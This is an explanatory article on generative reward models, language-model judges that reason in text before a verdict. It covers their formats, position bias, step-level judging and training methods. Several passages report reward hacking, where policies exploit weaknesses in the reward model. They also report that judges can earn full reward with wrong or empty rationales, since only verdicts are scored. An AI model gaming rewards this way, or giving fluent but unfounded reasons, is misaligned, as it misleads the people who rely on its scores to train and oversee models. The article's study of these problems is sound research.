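# Generative reward models: how they judge by written reasoning, and why that reasoning is hard to supervise

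## What a generative reward model is

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates another language model's output by reasoning in text. It takes in a prompt and one or more responses, and ends its reasoning with a verdict, which is either the response it prefers or a score. Developers use the verdicts to train other models and to pick the best of several answers to a question. The older kind of reward model gives only a number, without reasons.

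### Why training needs a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it does not make it answer requests well, so developers train it further using feedback on its answers. For some tasks a program can supply that feedback, because unit tests can check code and a known answer can check a maths solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers are not useful where no reference answer exists. They can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, for example. People can judge this, but a training run needs far more judgments than people can give at a reasonable cost, so developers train a model to judge in their place.

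The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out as background to their own method. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns those responses a higher probability, token by token. The model then writes pairs of responses to new prompts, annotators mark the one they prefer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy π is to maximise the average of

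r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward, and the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The constant β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. The penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model, since a policy under strong optimisation may find responses that score well and are no better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

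Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens the same procedure by training a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. DPO matters here mainly because researchers also use it to train judges.

### The scalar reward model

A conventional reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), instead of probabilities for the next token. Researchers call it a scalar reward model.

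Annotators supply comparisons and no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then minimises the loss

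−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the annotated pairs, with y⁺ as the response that the annotator preferred.

Suppose the model gives the preferred response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the implied probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. In both cases training pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, but the push is 2.7 times as strong in the second case. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

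A scalar model is fast because it reads the prompt and response once and outputs a number. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is also a weakness, because the model must do all its reasoning in that single pass and doesn't use its ability to generate text to work through the problem.

### Evaluation as text generation

The generative alternative keeps the language model's original last layer and treats evaluation as one more writing task. Given a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, the model first generates a rationale c, the text of its reasons, and then a verdict v:

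c ~ π(· | x, y₁, y₂), then v ~ π(· | x, y₁, y₂, c)

The verdict comes last so that the model can use the rationale to produce it. The model may compare two responses, as here, or score one alone. A generative reward model of this kind is often called a judge, the term used from here on.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares a generative verifier with one that outputs only a score, using a grade-school maths problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for taking both. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8, and concludes that Tim saves $42. The score-only verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier worked through the steps in writing, found that the bundle should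 cost $16, and answered "No"; its score, averaged over repeated attempts, was 0.0015. This is a single case that the researchers picked to illustrate their method.

A generative judge still predicts text, as the model did in pretraining, so researchers hoped that skills such as arithmetic and following instructions would carry over to evaluation. The judge can also use more computation on a hard case, by writing a longer rationale or by producing many rationales and averaging the verdicts (Zhang and colleagues used 32). A scalar model uses the same amount of computation on every response of a given length, however hard the response is to judge.

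Generative reward models are also attractive because people can read their reasons. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the request is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names two, and the other names three. An untrained judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and prefers the response with three animals because it is more comprehensive. A reader can see from this rationale that the judge rewarded detail and ignored the number in the request. A scalar model with the same fault would have given the wrong response a slightly higher score, with no explanation.

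A generative reward model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens where a scalar model outputs one number. Liu and colleagues list the added delay among the main practical obstacles to using generative reward models.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

The first widely used judges had no special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, prompted GPT-4 and other chat models to compare answers and checked the verdicts against about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The team named scalability and "explainability" as the two key benefits of using models as judges. They also tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in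 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 6 when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning. Ten questions are too few to settle much, but later work also moved towards judges that reason in steps.

But prompted judges generally did worse than scalar reward models at predicting which of two responses people would prefer, as Ankner and colleagues noted in 2024. Three groups set out that year to train judges for the task.

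Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, fine-tuned models to write a step-by-step check of a solution followed by "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. When their verifier chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 percent. They found that model-written rationales for the training data were often poor even after they kept only those that ended in the right verdict, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They improved the data by giving the model that wrote the rationales a correct solution to compare against.

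Ankner and colleagues built a hybrid model that writes a critique and then passes the prompt, response and critique to a scalar layer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts each with a better and a worse response, the hybrid was more accurate than an ordinary scalar model by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when they used the model to choose the best of 16 responses. The hybrid's choices beat a fixed competitor's responses more often than the scalar model's choices did, by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion.

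Mahan and colleagues dropped the scalar layer and trained a judge on its own rationales, using DPO to favour those that led to the correct verdict over those that did not. The judge roughly matched a Bradley-Terry model on data like the training data, but did much better on unfamiliar data. After training on one collection of reasoning problems, the judge got 87.2 percent of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. This is perhaps the strongest argument for judges among the early results, because a policy in training keeps producing responses unlike any that the reward model has seen.

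In 2025 the field moved to training judges with reinforcement learning. Developers had improved models' maths by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the models free to reason as they liked before answering. They trained judges the same way, with the human preference label in place of the correct answer. DeepSeek-GRM was one of the first. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as a generalist judge that writes its own principles for each evaluation. By December NVIDIA was training at scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes turning a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters into a judge, whose accuracy on two public benchmarks rose steadily during training.

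### Data and benchmarks

Research on judges relies on a few shared resources. HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA, contains human preferences between pairs of responses and the annotators' written feedback. The dataset is unusually valuable because of this feedback, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) both use as a reference for what good reasons look like.

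Four benchmarks measure verdict accuracy, the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference label.

- RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors in content and whether differences of style, such as length and formatting, mislead it.
- JudgeBench uses pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is not, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.
- RewardBench 2, by Saumya Malik and colleagues (2025), is a harder successor to RewardBench and mostly has the judge find the one good response among four.
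- PPE-Preference draws its pairs and labels from the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models.

*JudgeBench* (2024) showed early on how hard the task could be. GPT-4o scored 56.57 percent, not far above guessing, with a prompt that had it write its own answer before judging. Current models are much stronger.

Unlike the other benchmarks, Arena-Hard v2 tests policies. A language model compares a policy's answers to difficult user requests with those of a fixed baseline, and the score is how often the policy wins. Researchers use it to check whether a judge that does well on the other benchmarks also trains a good policy, which is not always the case. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on labelled pairs may be a poor guide to how a reward model performs in use.

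### Use in current training

Large laboratories now use judges to train their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it gave up scalar reward models in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. It still uses a simple rule or test where one can check the output. For everything else, it writes rubrics (lists of criteria for a good response), and a judge evaluates the policy's output against them. The policy itself is the judge, since DeepSeek trains one network by reinforcement learning both to respond and to evaluate responses. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust and says that the method needs only a small amount of human annotation, but it gives no measurements to support this. Because the policy and the judge share a network, a misconception in one may well appear in the other.

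NVIDIA's engineers wrote in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Half a year later, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they reported that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy. They found that judges that reason reduce the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". They therefore built a bigger judge from the Ultra model itself and trained it on more data. This judge also accepts written principles, so the engineers can look for weaknesses in the policy after each round of training and target them in the next round without retraining the judge.

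*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a judge with a second model that lowers the judge's reward when the judge reaches a correct preference through flawed logic.

That precaution is not standard. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual training reward for a judge, which is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The rationale does not affect this reward, so a judge can earn the full reward with reasons that are wrong, empty or irrelevant. Readers will still see a fluent explanation next to a correct verdict, and may well trust it more than they would a bare number.

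## Setting up the judgment: formats, prompts and scores

Before training a judge, developers have to decide what it reads and what form its answer takes. These choices largely determine how much compute each judgment takes. They also introduce errors, the best known being that the judge favors a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

### What the judge reads

The judge's input always contains the user's prompt and at least one response. A pointwise judge scores a single response, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form that covers both. The judge takes a query, a list of candidate answers and a set of criteria, and writes a text from which a program extracts either a score for each answer or a ranking.

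Some judges also get a reference answer, so much of their work is comparing the response with it. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that doesn't provide a reference answer. Judges mark solutions to hard maths problems as right or wrong, and see only the finished solution, without the long trial and error that came before it. Half the solutions are wrong, so guessing scores 50 percent. Existing models that reason at length before answering scored 73.7 to 78.7 percent, and those that don't scored 55.1 to 69.1 percent.

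The criteria can be a fixed list, such as helpfulness and accuracy, or a rubric written for the particular request. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested rubrics written for each request by a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, and given to a smaller judge that answers without reasoning. The study measured the judge's agreement with the strong model's own scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained judge, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for a judge already trained on the strong model's scores, so training on those scores seems to have taught it most of what the rubrics contained. Because the same model wrote the rubrics and provided the reference scores, the results probably overstate the rubrics' benefit somewhat.

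A judge can also write its own rubric. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that has the judge first classify the request as conversational or as needing reasoning, such as maths or code. For a conversational request, the judge writes and justifies weighted criteria, then compares the two responses against them. For a reasoning request, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own solution. In an example from slides that Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, the judge's first criterion is empathy and emotional validation. The judge notes that the first response validates the user's emotions, and it chooses that response.

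Their best judge averaged 81.5 percent on three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model in the comparison. The two also had different base models and training, so the gap can't be attributed to the rubric step alone. The judge writes the rubric as part of its rationale, so if it picks poor criteria or solves the problem wrongly, it will measure both responses against its own mistake.

The wording of the prompt also matters, at least for untrained judges. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words in the instruction could move a judge's score on a maths benchmark by 3 to 4 points. Judges trained with a given prompt may depend less on its details. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, one trained with a simple instruction to think and the other with an instruction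 to plan the evaluation and then carry it out. Their scores were within 2.3 points of each other on every benchmark.

### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Mahan and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing the verdict v. In answer-only judging, the model gives it at once:

v ~ π(· | x, y₁, y₂)

In reasoning-first judging, the usual form for a generative reward model, the model writes a rationale c and then a verdict that depends on both c and the input. Answer-only judging lacks the written reasoning that sets judges apart from scalar models, but it is still generative in a narrow sense because the verdict is a token from the model's ordinary vocabulary.

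Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B judged much more accurately when it reasoned first. Mahan and colleagues found that it matched the labels on 52.25 percent of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, when it answered at once, and on 67.75 percent when it reasoned before answering. On RewardBench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.60 to 75.18 percent. Both higher figures come from a majority vote over 32 rationales, so the voting may account for part of the gain. After training on UltraFeedback, the answer-only judge and the best reasoning judge both scored around 73 to 74 percent on that dataset. Training doesn't always remove the advantage, however. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained pairwise judges of both kinds from Qwen3-8B, and the reasoning judge matched the reference judge's verdict on 94.8 percent of pairs, compared with 90.0 percent for the answer-only judge.

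Answer-only judging has come back in 2026 because it is cheap. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight of them with five current language models that wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Accuracy was about the same on the unaltered prompts, but the language models cost 37 times as much at the median, mostly because of the explanation. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a comparison in which one typed model trailed GPT-6 by at most three points when the text alone was enough to settle the verdict. It did clearly worse on maths and code, where one might expect working through the problem to help.

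A reasoning-first judge has no single, easily read probability for its verdict, because the verdict depends on which rationale it happened to write. The full probability is a sum over every rationale it could have written:

P(v | x, y₁, y₂) = Σ_c π(c | x, y₁, y₂) · π(v | x, y₁, y₂, c)

This sum covers too many possible texts to compute exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling some rationales and averaging the results. Suppose four rationales lead the judge to give response A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10. The estimate is their average, 0.70. Counting votes instead gives A three out of four, or 0.75. A single probability measures how strongly the judge favors A after one rationale, and is little guide to how often it would argue for A if it started again. Someone who sampled only the first rationale would see 0.95 and think the judge nearly certain.

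### From text to a number

Training and ranking need numbers. If the judge answers a yes-or-no question about a response, the usual number is the probability of "Yes". Several tokens can express the same answer (with a capital or without, for instance), so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens for each answer and rescales:

p(Yes) = q(Yes tokens) / (q(Yes tokens) + q(No tokens))

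where q is the judge's probability for the next token at the place of the verdict. If the "Yes" tokens have 0.72, the "No" tokens 0.18 and everything else 0.10, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. A program that kept only the word "Yes" would treat this response the same as one with a score of 0.99, which makes ranking many responses difficult.

Alternatively, the judge writes a score, say from 0 to 9, and a program parses it from the text. This is simple and works with any model, but whole numbers produce many ties. Developers with access to the token probabilities can instead use the expected score, Σ s·p(s), which weights each possible score s by its probability. If a judge has p(6) = 0.2, p(7) = 0.5 and p(8) = 0.3 for one response, the expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. If it has p(6) = 0.4, p(7) = 0.5 and p(8) = 0.1 for another, the expected score is 6.7. The most likely score is 7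 in both cases. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by using a single whole-number score as a main reason why a judge's scores can disagree with its own comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues used the expected score as the training reward because it separates responses more finely.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution consistently beat the most likely score. The gain shrinks when the judge writes a rationale first, because the probabilities then often concentrate on one score, and the mean and the most likely score nearly coincide. Dropping the rationale and taking the mean often did better. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best score range changed with the judge and the dataset.

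### Scoring a group of responses

In reinforcement learning the policy usually writes several responses to each prompt, and each needs a reward. A pointwise judge scores them one at a time. A pairwise judge has to compare them with each other, and Liu, Yu and colleagues then take each response's average win rate as its reward. For response yᵢ in a group of G responses,

reward(yᵢ) = (number of other responses that yᵢ beats) / (G − 1)

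With eight responses, one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. If each pair gets one verdict, the rewards in a group always average one half, however good the responses are. This doesn't matter in their set-up, because their training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

A bigger problem with pairwise judging is the number of judge calls. Eight responses need 8 pointwise calls, but they form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. Sixteen responses need 16 pointwise calls, but they form 120 pairs, which take 240 calls to judge in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments.

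### Position bias

Pairwise judges can favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. It picks A in the first case and B in the second, which is the first response both times. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which here gives (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55, a slight preference for A. Each response appears once in each position, so a constant advantage for either position cancels out.

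The flipped verdict shows that order affected this judge's output more than the difference between the responses did. Moving A from second to first place added 0.30 to its probability, while the averaged preference for A is only 0.05 above an even split. The responses may be about equally good, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality. It is also possible that one response is clearly better and the judge failed to detect the difference.

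On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, the second explanation is often right. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small judges on 534 of its pairs, and 31 to 50 percent of the verdicts flipped when the responses were swapped. In the original order, the judges were right on 60 to 69 percent of pairs where the verdict held and 47 to 51 percent of pairs where it flipped. A judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so neither choice is good evidence of which response is correct. Even among the stable verdicts, 31 to 40 percent were wrong.

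Ordinary accuracy hides much of the effect of response order, so Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. A judge that always chose the first response would score 50 percent on ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, and zero on position-consistent accuracy. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25 percent on the consistent measure. On a set of pairs with checkable answers, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B model got about 54 percent in each order but 30.2 percent on the consistent measure, not much better than random choice. Their own 70-billion-parameter judge got about 72 percent in each order and 61.2 percent on the consistent measure.

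The bias is much weaker in recent language models. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the responses, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges of the 2024 generation. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order, but all eight typed decision models still showed the bias, with up to 24 changes in 100. Averaging over both orders removed the bias and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, but it required judging each pair twice.

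It is too early to stop checking for position bias, though. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured it in comparisons of summaries and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. Swapping the order also doesn't correct a judge's other biases. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the 2026 models too often marked down the better response when it contained padding, and that an emotional tone also affected their judgments.

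The way researchers read the verdict can also distort the measurement. Some evaluation software skips the generated text and compares the probabilities of the two verdict tokens at the first position. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using small judges and a prompt that called for a single character. On 12 to 49 percent of pairs, depending on the model and settings, Qwen3 judges would have begun with something else, often the start of their reasoning. On such pairs, verdicts forced from the first token flipped 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when the judges could write first. Nearly all of the forced flips favored the response shown first. Overall accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten settings, so checking accuracy alone would probably not reveal the problem.

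### Judging each step of a solution

A judge can also grade a solution step by step, in which case researchers call it a process reward model. This suits long maths solutions, where a single verdict doesn't show where the error is and a solver can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Older process reward models are classifiers that output a number for each step. Generative ones write out a check of each step before labelling it.

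Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM writes one long check of the whole solution and marks each step as correct or incorrect. In one example, a solver cuts a 1 × 1 × 1 cube from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block and claims that the surface area stays at 40. The judge recomputes the block's area, reasons that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts the step after expressing doubt for a while. To train the judge, they had another model write checks of solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have labelled every step. They kept 1,000 checks whose labels all agreed with the human ones, which gave them about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1 percent of the dataset. The trained judge beat a classifier trained on the entire dataset by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution.

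In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a judge without human step labels. Their solver divides its reasoning into chunks, each with one purpose. After each chunk, they have the solver finish the problem 16 times and record how often it reaches the right answer. At 7 billion parameters, labels based on how a chunk changes this success rate gave better results than labels that call a chunk good if any attempt succeeds. The simpler labels treat a chunk that raises the rate from 10 to 50 percent the same as one that lowers it from 60 to 55. The judge learns by reinforcement learning to reason about each chunk and predict its label. It scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for the best comparable classifier. In a separate comparison with a slightly different labelling method, removing the written reasoning but keeping the reinforcement learning lowered the score from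 60.5 to 47.9. Labelling the chunks took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, which helps explain why step labels are scarce.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that does not depend on the judge's prose. The judge writes a short Python program to test each step and receives the program's output before it answers. The step's score is the probability of "Yes", which can be averaged over several sampled checks. With that extra computation, the 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed a 72-billion-parameter classifier on ProcessBench.

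These labels apply to the solver's steps, not to the judge's reasoning about them. In the example of the block, the label marks the solver's claim about the faces as correct, but it doesn't show whether the judge reached that verdict through sound reasoning. Xiong and colleagues reward the judge when its "Positive" or "Negative" matches the label, whatever analysis came before. Khalifa and colleagues filtered their training checks by the step labels, but acknowledge that some spurious reasoning may have remained. A step judge has more verdicts to learn from than an ordinary judge, but its own reasoning is just as unsupervised.

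### Choosing a format

Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring one, particularly for a small model. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested whether small judges could tell sound reasoning from reasoning contaminated by a hint. When scoring each text alone, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were right 52.8 and 53.9 percent of the time, close to guessing. When comparing pairs, they ranked a better text above a worse one about 68 and 73 percent of the time. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since a pointwise judge can rank texts sensibly and still set the threshold between good and bad in the wrong place. But setting that threshold correctly is part of a pointwise judge's task. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same argument about pointwise judging, and improved a small pointwise judge by 2.5 points by adding pairwise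 examples to its training.

Pointwise judging has no position bias because the judge scores each response alone, and its computation grows linearly with the number of responses. Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same preference pairs. At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge ranked 53.8 percent of the pairs with checkable answers correctly, while the best pairwise judge got 43.9 percent right in both orders. At 70 billion, the figures were closer, at 65.0 and 61.2 percent, and both judges scored 60.0 on JudgeBench. The pointwise judges were consistent but gave tied scores on 9.4 percent of the checkable pairs at the smaller size and 13.7 percent at the larger.

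This comparison slightly understates how well pairwise judges can do, because it counts every flipped verdict as a failure, whereas a developer who averaged the two orders would recover some of those pairs. For a single pair, both methods also need two calls, since a pointwise judge needs one for each response and a pairwise judge one for each order. Pairwise judging therefore makes most sense for a few close comparisons, and pointwise judging for the large groups of responses that reinforcement learning produces. Step-level judging is worth its extra labels when the location of an error matters, as when a solver can discard a bad step and try again. Xiong and colleagues used their judge this way to raise a 7-billion-parameter solver's score on a standard maths test from 73.3 to as much as 79.0 percent. But their labels depend on checking final answers automatically, so the method does not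 carry over easily to requests that have no single right answer.

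## Training a judge on preference labels

A preference dataset records a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that people preferred, but rarely why they preferred it. A scalar reward model can learn from this data directly because it only has to score the preferred response higher than the other. A judge has to write a rationale before its verdict, and ordinary supervised training needs an example of every token the judge should write. The dataset usually supplies only the verdict, not the several hundred words of rationale that should come before it.

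Developers can have a stronger model write the rationales that preference labels lack, or have the judge write its own and keep those that end in the right verdict. Since 2025 they have mostly used reinforcement learning, which needs no example rationales because it rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches the label. Many judges first learn to copy example rationales and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

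### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes a judgment for each pair, and the judge learns to reproduce it token by token. For a teacher's rationale c and a label l, the loss is

−log π(c | x, y₁, y₂) − log π(l | x, y₁, y₂, c)

The first term makes the teacher's rationale more probable, and the second makes the correct verdict more probable given that rationale. A 500-token rationale contributes 500 terms to this sum and the verdict only one or two, so most of the training is spent imitating the teacher's writing.

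The developer has to decide whether to show the teacher the label. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues gave the label to a teacher such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to justify the preferred response. Every judgment then matches the label, so no pair has to be discarded. But because the teacher is given the conclusion before it writes the reasoning, it could presumably justify the label on a mislabelled pair too.

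In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, judge each pair ten times without seeing the label. They dropped any pair for which none of the ten judgments matched the label, which left about 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. The judge therefore never trained on the dropped pairs, which probably include the hardest and the mislabelled ones. For each remaining pair, they kept the longest correct judgment. Judges trained on the longest judgments were more accurate on every benchmark than judges trained on the shortest, though they also wrote more.

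Hong and colleagues also tested which part of the teacher's output a judge should train on. The teacher, QwQ-32B, thinks at length and then writes a tidy explanation of its verdict. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the explanations scored 67.5 percent on RM-Bench, and one trained on the long thinking scored 75.2. Their dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, is one of the few in which annotators wrote down their reasons. A judge trained on those reasons scored 67.8 percent on RM-Bench, slightly less than a scalar model trained on the same pairs (68.3). The human reasons did help on pairs from the same dataset, where that judge scored 81.0 percent, against 76.1 for the judge trained on the teacher's explanations. The long thinking seems to help more on unfamiliar cases because it includes the checks and second thoughts that led to the verdict, while an explanation mostly reports the verdict.

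Training a judge to copy another model's judgments can also make it worse. Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on judgments by GPT-4, and its accuracy fell from about 68 to 62.6 percent on UltraFeedback and from about 75 to 70.5 percent on RewardBench. Accuracy rose to 71.7 and 78.3 percent when they used GPT-4's judgments only for the first round of training and the judge's own for two more rounds. They suspect that GPT-4's rationales were too different from what the smaller model would write. On a new prompt, such a judge soon produces text that resembles neither its training examples nor what it wrote before training, and it hasn't been trained to continue from such text.

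Chen and colleagues found that distillation did help a 32-billion-parameter model. After training on about 9,000 teacher judgments, it averaged 79.2 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 76.6 percent for the same model trained on the verdicts alone. The two studies differ in teacher, judge size and rationale length, so it isn't clear which of these made distillation work.

### Learning from the judge's own attempts

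Without a teacher, the judge can learn from examples it writes itself. Mahan and colleagues adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and colleagues for teaching models to reason. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair. A program keeps only the judgments whose verdict matches the label and fine-tunes the judge on them with the same loss as in distillation. The fine-tuned judge then writes a new set of judgments, and the cycle repeats.

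The STaR judge scored 67.4 percent on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained model. One reason is that poor rationales pass the filter when the judge guesses correctly, as Zhang and colleagues had found with their verifier. Another is that the judge trains on text it was already likely to write. Easy pairs also supply more of the training examples than hard ones. If the judge is right nine times in ten on one pair and once in ten on another, the easy pair contributes nine times as many examples.

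Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They removed the easy pairs, which the model got right on every attempt. For pairs it could not solve, they told the model which response was best and asked again. Zelikman's method has a similar step, called rationalisation. The hint recovers hard examples, but they noticed that the model then sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks, since a model that is given the answer doesn't have to work it out. Leaving out the judgments written with the hint lowered the average benchmark score from 68.8 to 68.0, and leaving out those written without it lowered the score to 67.4.

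Mahan and colleagues found a similar weakness in a judge trained on rationales written with knowledge of the answer. It did as well as their best judge on data like the training data, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

Their best judge learned from its mistakes as well. For each pair they took a judgment that reached the right verdict (c⁺, v⁺) and one that reached the wrong verdict (c⁻, v⁻), and applied DPO to the two texts. The loss is

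−log σ( β · [ log π(c⁺, v⁺)/π_ref(c⁺, v⁺) − log π(c⁻, v⁻)/π_ref(c⁻, v⁻) ] )

where every probability also depends on the prompt and the two responses, and π_ref is the judge before training. This judge scored 73.9 percent on UltraFeedback, 6.5 points more than the STaR judge. On UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, it scored 90.2 percent, against 68.8 for the untrained model. Right and wrong judgments share most of their wording and layout, and the subtraction largely cancels what they share. Fine-tuning on right judgments alone spends most of its effort on exactly that common material.

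The preference labels can be artificial too. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Tianlu Wang and colleagues generated pairs by a method that Whitehouse and colleagues later reused. A model rewrites an instruction to ask for something slightly different, then answers the rewritten version. The answer may be well written, but it responds to the wrong request, so it can be labeled the worse response in the pair without human annotation. A judge trained on these pairs may learn mainly to notice answers that are off the point, which is only one way a response can be bad.

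### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy. Nearly all the recent judges are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. Older algorithms train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO gets this estimate by having the model try the same prompt several times and averaging the rewards.

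For each pair the judge writes a group of G judgments. Judgment i earns a reward rᵢ, say 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group, s is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments and six are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each right judgment gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. (Some versions, including that of Hong and colleagues, divide by G − 1 in the standard deviation, which gives +0.54 and −1.62.)

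The algorithm then adjusts the judge to increase

(1/G) · Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

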